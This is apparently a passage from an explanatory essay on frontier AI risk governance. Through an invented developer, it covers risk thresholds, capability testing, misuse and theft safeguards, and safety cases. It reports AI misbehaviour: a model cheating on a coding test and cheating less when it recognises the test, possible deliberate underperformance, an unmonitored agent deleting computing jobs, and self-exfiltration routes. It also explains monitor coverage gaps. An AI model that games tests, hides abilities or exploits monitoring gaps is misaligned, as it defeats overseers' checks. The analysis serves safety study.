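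5. **Write down the least ability that changes the outcome.** For Larkspur, this is helping novices recover from mistakes well enough to finish work they would otherwise rarely finish.
6. **Choose a test and a comparison.** Volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in task, half with the model and half without it.

Larkspur's threat model points to a threshold for troubleshooting rather than knowledge of pathogens, so a model could do very well in a biology exam and still fall below it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes a similar distinction. Models in its lowest tier mostly collect public information that takes an expert to use, while those in the next tier give a non-specialist something close to a conversation with an expert.

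A threshold also depends on what the model's help is compared with. OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. If Larkspur instead compared each new model with the best one on sale at the time, each release might add only a little, and the threshold might never be reached even as the total help grew enormous. A fixed date prevents that, but it also attributes to Larkspur's model help that people can already get elsewhere.

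Small differences in wording can also change which models cross a threshold. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help with creating a known threat. Anthropic's nearest equivalent concerns help with creating or obtaining a weapon *and* deploying it, so a model that helped only with production might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

### A tolerance and two indicators

A threshold tells Larkspur when it needs safeguards, but not how good they have to be. Campos and colleagues (2025) proposed a scheme that connects the two, which Stelling and colleagues use as their benchmark. It borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and has three parts:

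- The **risk tolerance** sets the limit that the residual risk must stay under.
- A **key risk indicator** is a measurable sign of danger, such as the share of novices who finish a task with the model's help.
- A **key control indicator** is a measurable sign that safeguards work, such as the share of determined attackers they stop.

If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the paired control indicator must reach a matching one. The company uses its threat model to show that meeting the control threshold keeps the residual risk below the tolerance, with a margin for error. If the company can't meet the control threshold, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

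OpenAI already does part of this by choosing, for each safeguard, a way to measure effectiveness and a level the safeguard must reach. But its framework has no numerical tolerance to justify why a particular level is enough.

### Larkspur does the sum

Suppose Larkspur will accept a one in 100,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack killing at least a thousand people. It makes these estimates, all invented:

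| Input | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year by people who would use the model | 5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds without the model | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that it succeeds with the model's unrestricted help | 21 in 10,000 |
| Added chance per attempt | 20 in 10,000, or 1 in 500 |

Five attempts a year, each adding a risk of 1 in 500, give a yearly risk of about 1 in 100. That is a thousand times the tolerance, so the safeguards may let through only one attacker in a thousand. Larkspur therefore sets its control threshold at 99.9%.

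This figure applies to attackers, who can try more than once. Suppose Larkspur's filter blocks 99.9% of harmful requests, which seems to meet the target, and each attacker makes fifty independent attempts. An attacker's chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 2,000, roughly 49 times the tolerance.

Larkspur adds account monitoring, which stops 98% of the people who beat the filter from learning anything useful. Only 2% of the 4.9% now succeed, or just under one attacker in a thousand. This barely meets the tolerance. The estimate also assumes that people who can beat the filter are no better than others at hiding from the monitoring, which is doubtful. A thief who copied the model's weights would avoid both safeguards, so Larkspur should reserve part of its tolerance for theft.

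The same calculation helps set the risk threshold. Without safeguards, Larkspur could tolerate an added chance of only two in a million per attempt, and no trial with volunteers could detect so small a change. It therefore sets the threshold at the smallest gain its trial can reliably detect, for example 25% of novices finishing the stand-in task with the model compared with 10% without it. Larkspur must apply the full safeguards once a model reaches that threshold.

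### Are the numbers worth having?

One objection is that Larkspur made the numbers up. If the number of attempts and the added chance could each be ten times higher or lower, the safeguards might need to stop anywhere from 90% to 99.999% of attackers. A company could choose estimates that justify the safeguards it already has, and the result would look more scientific than admitting it doesn't know. There is also no long record of accidents to correct the estimates with, as there is in aviation.

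Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Its policy now relies on developers making a strong argument for safety, though Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

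Stelling and colleagues reply that a company without a stated risk tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses. Outsiders can't challenge an unstated tolerance or tell when the company has relaxed it. The review found that companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching measurable conditions, and every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance.

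Sceptics can answer that a threshold doesn't need a probability to be checkable. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and expertise that perhaps a few hundred people have. A biologist could dispute each of those details. But they describe only the danger and don't specify how much of it may remain once the safeguards are in place.

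The objection applies more strongly to a single exact figure than to a range. Larkspur's filter, which lets 4.9% of attackers through, would be good enough under the most hopeful estimates but far too weak under the central ones. Larkspur can use this gap to decide which estimates to spend money on improving. It should publish the tolerance with the range and the reasoning, so that others can substitute their own numbers.

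### Catastrophes only, or everyday harms too?

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic likewise wants its policy to focus on its most central measures, and handles other concerns through its usage rules and research on social effects. One practical argument for this approach is that staff who have to review every biased answer have less time for weapons tests. Another is that a company can often find and fix a reversible harm after release.

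The case for a wider plan is that everyday harms are easier to measure and may affect far more people. Suppose an employer uses Larkspur's model to rank job applicants, and the model gives lower scores to people with foreign names. Researchers could test this by submitting identical applications under different names. The harm would still not meet OpenAI's criteria, because employers discriminated long before AI and Larkspur can correct the model. Emotional dependence on a chatbot might not meet them either, since it builds up slowly and people may recover. The criteria can therefore exclude a type of harm before anyone has estimated its total size.

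The choice of which risks to plan for became disputed when OpenAI changed how it treats persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would stop specifically testing persuasive ability, although recent models had already reached its "medium" risk level. Fortune (2025) found experts split over the new edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

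OpenAI answered that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions across society. It still bans the use of its products for political campaigning, investigates influence operations, and studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being. Those measures may well do more good than a laboratory test of persuasion, but none of them sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must delay a release.

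Developers have less choice about which risks to plan for under European law. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so widespread discrimination could fall within it.

Separate plans make sense because testing a weapons filter takes different experts from testing a hiring tool. The plan for everyday harms should still have a threshold, a test and a required response. Larkspur could promise to stop selling its model for hiring if the model's shortlisting rates for matched applicants differ by more than five percentage points, and to resume only when it has closed the gap. A researcher with a few thousand test applications could check whether Larkspur kept that promise.

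## Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

Once Larkspur has written its thresholds, it has to find out whether its model has reached any of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) is still one of the clearest public descriptions of how to do this, although the company's current policy is much less specific about methods. Version 2.1 required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even if somebody stole the model and improved it with widely available techniques. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

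### When to test

A full assessment takes weeks of expert work, so a developer needs a rule for when to start one. Anthropic first did a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met this standard if it had four times the effective compute. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as more computing, so a model has four times as much as its predecessor if it performs as the predecessor would have with four times the training compute. A model also met the standard after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting, which can make an existing model more capable. Anthropic used elapsed time because it had no better way to measure these improvements. It aimed to finish the full assessment within about a month.

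Testing just before release is too late if staff have already used the model for months. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model that is more capable than its public ones and that it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company reviewed Model 2 before using it widely and first tried it in places with better controls. But thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a review at that stage is much shorter than one before release and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

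### Benchmarks, experts and volunteers

Developers start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, because they are easy to run repeatedly during training. Larkspur, whose biology threshold concerns troubleshooting, might write 300 short accounts of failed experiments and ask the model what went wrong in each. A low score would be good evidence that the model is below the threshold, but a high score would show only that it can diagnose mistakes on paper when someone else has already picked out the relevant details.

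In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model, then judge whether its advice would work. They can spot a fatal error in otherwise convincing instructions, which a multiple-choice test would miss. They are less good at judging how a beginner would cope, because they fill in missing steps without noticing.

A human trial like Larkspur's measures that directly, as long as the researchers assign volunteers to the two groups at random. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one that ran in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers gave 153 novices tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet.

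Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. None of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

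This is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025. The results make a gain of more than about seven percentage points look unlikely, but so few people finished that a gain of seven points would double the share of novices who succeed. Developers had also replaced the tested models by the time the results appeared in 2026. A developer can hardly delay every release for a trial this long, so it will usually have to combine an old trial with new benchmarks and guess at the difference between the models.

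### Getting the most out of the model

How hard testers should try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities depends on what an attacker could do. Under version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic assumed that attackers might bypass a model's refusals or steal the model, so it tested versions without the safety training that makes a model refuse. At a minimum, it also fine-tuned them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Testers had to consider what other resources a realistic attacker could have, such as expert prompting or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task).

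Allowing repeated attempts can by itself reverse a test result. A model that completes a task one time in ten has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent attempts. Whether Larkspur should count that as a success depends on whether an attacker could tell which attempt had worked. Someone attacking a computer system finds out in seconds, while someone growing a pathogen might need weeks and fresh materials to check each answer. Fifty attempts would therefore be realistic for a cyber test but far too many for some biology tests.

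More effort from testers may not help if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. thezvi describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of its Opus 4.8 model to chase high scores. The model often cheated on a test called ImpossibleCode. When the researchers presented the same exercise as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, often reasoning that it was expected to show restraint. Presenting the exercise this way had no significant effect on the model before this training. The experiment measured willingness to cheat rather than dangerous ability, but a model that can work out what a test is for could also work out when to hide such an ability by failing on purpose.

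### How much margin to leave

Models keep improving between tests, so a test has to give a warning before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Suppose Larkspur tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, and its tests give a warning at one sixth of the dangerous level. A model just below that warning level passes. By the next test, its effective compute is just under two thirds of the dangerous level, so Larkspur still has some room to act.

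The arithmetic works only if Larkspur knows what a model with six times the effective compute could do, and nobody could predict that with confidence. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because, it said, the science of testing was not mature enough to set one precisely. Instead, it informally forecast how much a model's results would improve before the next round of testing. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could also allow less than a fourfold increase before stronger protections were ready. Forecasting informally is more honest than using a number without evidence, but it depends heavily on the forecaster.

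### "Ruled out" and "cannot be ruled out"

At the end of the assessment, Anthropic's staff wrote a Capability Report arguing that the model was far enough below each threshold, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided whether the argument held. If they found that the evidence did not rule out the dangerous ability, Anthropic had to apply the stronger safeguards and then check that the model had not also reached the next threshold.

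A trial can find no statistically significant benefit without ruling out that the model has reached the threshold. Larkspur sets its threshold at a gain of 15 percentage points, with 25% of novices succeeding with the model and 10% without it. It recruits 100 people for each group, and 18 succeed with the model against 10 without. The gain is eight points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 18. Since the interval includes zero, Larkspur could truthfully announce in a press release that the trial found no statistically significant benefit. But the interval also includes 15, so Larkspur hasn't ruled out that the model has reached the threshold. With the same percentages, it would need almost 190 people in each group to rule that out.

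A benchmark saturates when models score close to 100% on it, so it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Developers deliberately make many of these tests easier than the threshold so that they give early warning. A low score can therefore show that a model is below the threshold, but a perfect score doesn't show that the model has crossed it. As models improved, developers lost their best evidence that the models were safe, but still had no proof that they were dangerous. Anthropic had expected a long period in which it couldn't show that its models were close to a threshold but also couldn't rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

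Harder tests help for a while. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's models could complete software tasks that would take a person about four minutes in March 2024, and 12 hours two years later. The length of task they could complete therefore doubled roughly every three months. At that rate, a new test made up of 48-hour tasks, four times as long as today's model can manage, would be out of date in little more than six months, and writing good tasks of that length takes a great deal of expert time.

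Anthropic has since moved away from yes-or-no findings on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under version 3.0 of its policy. *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of part of that model's system card, describes less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall level of risk. An overall judgement can include evidence that a yes-or-no finding leaves out, but it is harder for an outsider to say what result would have changed it.

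### What went wrong in 2024

The shortcomings that Anthropic reported in October 2024 show how a developer can go wrong at almost every stage of testing. Some tests finished three days late because the teams were using the time to improve their elicitation, which was probably worth the delay.

The weak elicitation was the more serious problem. Anthropic disclosed it in an internal report and thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities. That may well be true, but Anthropic could only be sure by running the stronger tests.

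When its tests could not establish the sixfold buffer, Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered this acceptable while abilities grew fairly smoothly with scale, but conceded that it might need proper numeric predictions later. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy listed for testing autonomy, without updating the policy. Anthropic thought the new tasks were better, but the old policy could be read as requiring an update first.

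Anthropic allowed more time between rounds of testing. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Finally, it began to track gaps in elicitation systematically, which was the only change that directly addressed the most dangerous mistake.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how difficult testing can be. The company reworded it in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), *Version 3.1* (2026) and *Version 3.4* (2026), and then announced that it had met the threshold.

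| Version | What counted as crossing |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower threshold: a model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Upper threshold: effective compute grows as much in one year, observed or projected, as in two average years between 2018 and 2024 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; *or* Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without AI's help, plausibly because of automation |
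| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much |

To set the upper threshold in version 2.1, Anthropic estimated that computing power for the largest models had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms added a further factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after the main training run added another factor of three. The product is about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth at that rate is 35², which Anthropic rounded to a thousandfold, so the threshold is a thousandfold increase in a single year.

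At first, Anthropic would treat both thresholds as ruled out if a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This test was of little use once its models could manage 12-hour tasks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Most of its tests of autonomous work had saturated, and it relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) did not find Anthropic's case that month for very low risk adequately supported.

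Anthropic formally ruled out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower threshold, but it still did part of what it would have had to do if it could not rule this out. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered much of the same material. This was a sensible precaution, but it also let the company avoid saying that its evidence was no longer enough to rule out the threshold.

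Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold, so AI's ability to replace a junior researcher no longer triggered anything by itself. The requirement to make a case against sabotage remained under a separate threshold. Anthropic noted that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research.

In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant AI capabilities improving twice as fast. Readers had pointed out that it could also mean making researchers twice as productive. The two can differ widely. If AI writes all of Larkspur's code in half the time, but experiments still wait three weeks for computer chips, the models may improve only slightly faster. Anthropic also restored a second way to reach the threshold, based on replacing research staff, but changed it to cover the entire staff.

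The July change matters most when AI is making up for a slowdown. Suppose effective compute grew ninefold a year before AI helped with research. The easy improvements have since run out, so it would now grow only threefold a year without AI, but with AI's help it still grows ninefold. Ninefold growth is two years of threefold growth, so AI has doubled the rate of progress and the company has crossed the threshold under version 3.1. The company has not crossed it under version 3.4, because growth would also have to be double the old ninefold rate, which means 81-fold in a year.

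Anthropic argues that the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress doesn't resemble. This is reasonable for that danger, but it means a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report applied the new wording and concluded that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, but had not yet doubled its pace. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than before. Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code in the company's products, according to Webull, a trading platform that carries financial news, and the most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

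CoBench was one test on which models still had room to improve. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic treats 85% as the score of a model that could fully replace its research staff. However, the test does little to measure how well a model chooses which problems to work on, and a model could greatly speed up research long before it could replace all the researchers.

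Anthropic measured the rate of progress partly with an index that combines many benchmark scores. Recent Opus models were on the long-term trend. The Mythos models were several months ahead of it, but the company did not attribute that jump to AI doing the research. thezvi found it hard to reconcile a nearly straight line with Anthropic's own view that AI was speeding things up, unless progress was also getting harder. The July wording excludes that situation.

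He also argued that companies should honour a threshold even when they come to think that crossing it "should not count", and should change one only on much stronger grounds than they do now. Otherwise a developer in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to loosen the threshold. He would still allow some loosening, because companies that could never loosen their thresholds would make them too weak to begin with. Anthropic's changes are easier to defend than most because it published each one with reasons, but an outsider can't tell how much the changes were influenced by its models getting close to a threshold.

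On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allowed this because it applies if the company observes *or expects* a doubling.

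The company has good reasons to act on a forecast here. Measuring a year's progress can take a year, and by then the faster models already exist. Strong protections against theft also take a long time to build. Anthropic also warns in its policy that at this level AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. If the company waited for certainty, it could end up relying on tests that the models had helped to run.

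However, outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see what went into it. Nobody outside the company could have worked out from the August report that "not yet" would become "met" within three months. If Larkspur adopts a threshold based on expected progress, it should publish the forecast in each report, with a range and a date, so readers can see the threshold approaching and later compare the forecast with what happened.

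## Choosing safeguards and showing that they are enough

A developer that can't show its model is below a threshold has to plan for two kinds of attacker. One tries to get dangerous help from the model through the company's own website or software. The other steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Most safeguards against the first attacker don't work against the second, because the company can't filter a stolen model's answers or monitor what it does.

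Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company chose safeguards and argued that they were enough. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) consists of a deployment standard and a security standard. Anthropic first applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model needed them.

### Protecting against misuse

For ASL-3, Anthropic concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a system's protections, and did not try to block every dangerous fact. The experts it consulted thought that making a biological weapon takes a long time and often goes wrong, so an attacker would need to return to the model repeatedly. A method that works every day for two months would therefore help the attacker much more than a single leaked answer.

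The deployment safeguards have four layers, which Anthropic outlined in October 2024. The first is access controls. A vaccine laboratory may need answers that an ordinary customer shouldn't get, so Anthropic can exempt it from some filters after checking that it is a legitimate organisation with basic security and a record of following the rules. Everyone else's traffic goes through classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block the harmful ones. To train them, Anthropic listed which uses it prohibits, which are sensitive but may be allowed, and which are clearly fine, then generated artificial examples of each.

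The third layer is later monitoring. Slower and more accurate systems check past conversations. They can't stop an answer, but they can show how often the live classifiers miss something or block a harmless question. The last layer is rapid response. Anthropic pays outside researchers who report jailbreaks and hires firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. When one is found, a language model writes many variations on it, and Anthropic retrains its classifiers on these, aiming to finish within days or weeks.

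A company can monitor conversations later only if it keeps them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about that report on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, because the separate steps of a weapons project or a hacking campaign may each look harmless. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing will lose some privacy, and a plan should state that openly.

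All four layers also depend on the company running the model itself. Anthropic's standard notes that a developer that releases the weights, or lets outsiders fine-tune the model without supervision, may find it difficult or impossible to pass the required red-teaming, because fine-tuning can probably remove the safeguards easily.

### Protecting against theft

For security, Anthropic added more than 100 controls. An employee who needs the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Company laptops run only approved programs, and Anthropic plants decoys to catch intruders. In May 2025, 5.2% of its staff worked in security or related jobs, just inside the 5–10% that the standard anticipated.

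The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This slows theft because model files are very large. If Larkspur's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and its systems let out at most 50 gigabytes a day, a thief who has already broken in needs 40 days to copy everything, which gives Larkspur that long to notice. Anthropic called its own version of this control preliminary and said it expected to reach low enough limits over time.

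The strength such controls need depends on who is trying to get in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
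| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies on routine operations | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

Developers more often state the RAND security level a model should have than the level they have reached. Google DeepMind recommends level 2 with additions, which it calls 2+, at its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the controls it requires without giving a RAND level.

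ASL-3 has no RAND number either, but its scope puts it between levels 2 and 3. It covers criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but only basic insiders, meaning staff without access to the systems that process the weights. It leaves out states that specifically target Anthropic. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic still excluded these attackers in August 2026 and said no frontier developer could yet stop them. If that is right, no frontier developer has reached level 4.

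Even the narrower promise is disputed. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that "corporate espionage teams" must include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are among the world's most capable technology companies and also sell computing to AI developers. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic's August report lists ten security controls but redacts its caveats on six, without showing which six.

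Developers' security now falls well short of what they recommend. Anthropic recommends that the industry have roughly level 4 security once AI dramatically speeds up AI research. In its amended S-1 filing of 10 November, the company said it had reached that point, based on what it expects from future models. But Anthropic had removed its stronger security commitments from its policy earlier in the year, so it recommends level 4 security without committing to it.

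### Three filters that each stop 90%

Layering safeguards is attractive partly because several imperfect filters can together stop more harmful requests than any one of them alone. Suppose Larkspur has three filters, each of which stops 90% of harmful requests. If the filters fail independently, then out of 1,000 harmful requests the first lets through 100, the second lets through 10 of those, and the third lets through one, so together they stop 99.9%.

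Now suppose Larkspur trained all three filters on the same examples, and 80 of the 1,000 requests are of a kind that the examples didn't cover. Every filter misses those 80. Each also misses 20 of the other 920, independently of the others. Each filter still stops 90% when Larkspur tests it alone, as before. But the 80 requests pass all three, so the filters together stop only 92%.

| Requests that all three filters miss, out of 1,000 | Requests that get through | Share stopped |
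|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | About 11 | 98.9% |
| 50 | About 50 | 95.0% |
| 80 | About 80 | 92.0% |
| 100 | 100 | 90.0% |

A shared blind spot of just 1% makes the result more than ten times worse. Real attackers make it worse still because they don't choose requests at random. When they find a kind of request that works, they keep using it.

Larkspur can reduce the overlap by making the layers different, for example by adding a check on the account's whole history to a filter that reads single messages. It should also test the layers together on the same requests and count how many get through all of them. Multiplying the separate scores gives the right answer only if the failures are independent, and Larkspur has no reason to assume that.

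Even a combined test provides only limited evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, Larkspur would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes. Because its target from the earlier calculation concerns attackers rather than requests, each attempt would have to come from a different skilled person trying as hard as a real attacker, and no company is going to hire 3,000 such people.

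### Eleven months with the filters off

Layers can also fail together because a single switch turns them all off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the clearest public case. Like other developers, Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and it uses the results in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, none of this traffic passed through the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

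The fullest account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 contractors had access to models with these filters off and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for.

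Anthropic nominally had several layers of safeguards, but for these 50,000 people, a single setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. As a result, nothing reached the reviewers whose job was to catch the classifiers' mistakes.

ASL-3 already allowed a developer to give trusted users a version with weaker safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, provided equal assurance. The contractors had the weaker safeguards without equivalent controls. Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was open. It has since changed its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

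Anthropic then used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found a handful with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

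That conclusion is probably right, since a weapons project would need sustained help. But the check on the 378 red-teaming conversations was weak. Anthropic concedes that a dangerous person could probably have got a red-teaming job with a vendor. If three of the conversations had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all three about 78% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few days.

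Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it think similar problems were more likely to exist. To look for them, Larkspur could list every route by which anybody can reach the model, including contractors, testers and its own staff. Every day it would use each route to send a harmless message that the classifiers should flag, and somebody would get an alert if no flag appeared. Larkspur should also be suspicious if 50,000 people talk to the model for a month without setting off a single flag, because the most likely explanation is that the flagging system is broken.

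Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related fix. The company is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) with weaker protections than the agents should have.

### Building a safety case

Larkspur can't establish the 99.9% figure by testing, so it has to argue for it in a safety case, which has a main claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Larkspur's main claim might be that, over the next year and with its current safeguards, the model has at most a one in 100,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people. Larkspur breaks this claim into smaller ones that somebody could check.

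| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| About five people a year will seriously try to use the model for an attack | Past cases and expert estimates | Signs that the model itself attracts more attempts |
| Fewer than one in 1,000 of them will get useful help | Red-teaming of all the layers together | A blind spot that the testers share with the filters |
| None of them will steal the weights | Simulated break-ins and access records | An attacker stronger than those Larkspur planned for |
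| Larkspur will notice if a safeguard stops working | Daily test messages on every route | A route missing from the list |

The argument is Larkspur's earlier calculation, which turns these estimates into a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. The table is more useful than that figure because critics can challenge it row by row. The last column matters most. If Anthropic had filled in such a column for its classifiers in May 2025, someone might have asked about contractors.

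Anthropic has published arguments of this sort about sabotage by its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of a misaligned model taking actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". They wrote the report as practice for future obligations, and Anthropic released it with an internal review and a review by METR.

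The August 2026 report contains a longer version that covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company. It divides misalignment into three kinds: problems Anthropic knows about, unknown problems that would appear across many situations, and unknown problems that would appear only in particular situations. For each kind, the risk is the chance that the problem exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm the company would fail to prevent. Most of the section argues that enough of these quantities are low.

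Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight without getting caught. If the models lack these capabilities, the fact that nobody has seen serious sabotage is good evidence that there isn't any.

### Where the argument can break

thezvi notes Anthropic's own concession that many of the other claims fail if this one is false. The claims therefore have the same weakness as Larkspur's three filters. They look like separate lines of defence, but one mistake could defeat several at once. The main evidence is that the models do badly on tests of hiding their reasoning and actions, and a model that was good at hiding might do badly on purpose. Anthropic does list this among the report's limitations.

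The list of eight routes may also be incomplete. thezvi argues that showing how a company has dealt with eight dangers is little evidence that it could deal with a ninth, because the company designed its defences with those eight in mind. A more convincing test would be to have outsiders invent new dangers after the defences were finished and see how many the defences stopped.

Another part of the argument is that a model would have to misbehave so many times to do serious damage that Anthropic would catch it at least once. Whether Anthropic would catch it depends heavily on where the model misbehaves. ai.rud.is reports that one of Anthropic's monitors checked 25% of the potentially harmful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. If a model made 50 harmful attempts, a 25% sample would almost certainly include at least one, while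 a 0.2% sample would do so less than 10% of the time, and the monitor would still have to recognise the attempt as harmful. A single agent outside the monitoring once deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

Sometimes the evidence is too thin for careful reasoning to make up for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February case on automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence that Claude Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace a leading weapons specialist. It calculated that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

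Finally, the conclusion doesn't always follow from the argument. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" after models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported "very low". I would rather have a company overrule its own argument in this direction than follow it off a cliff, but 

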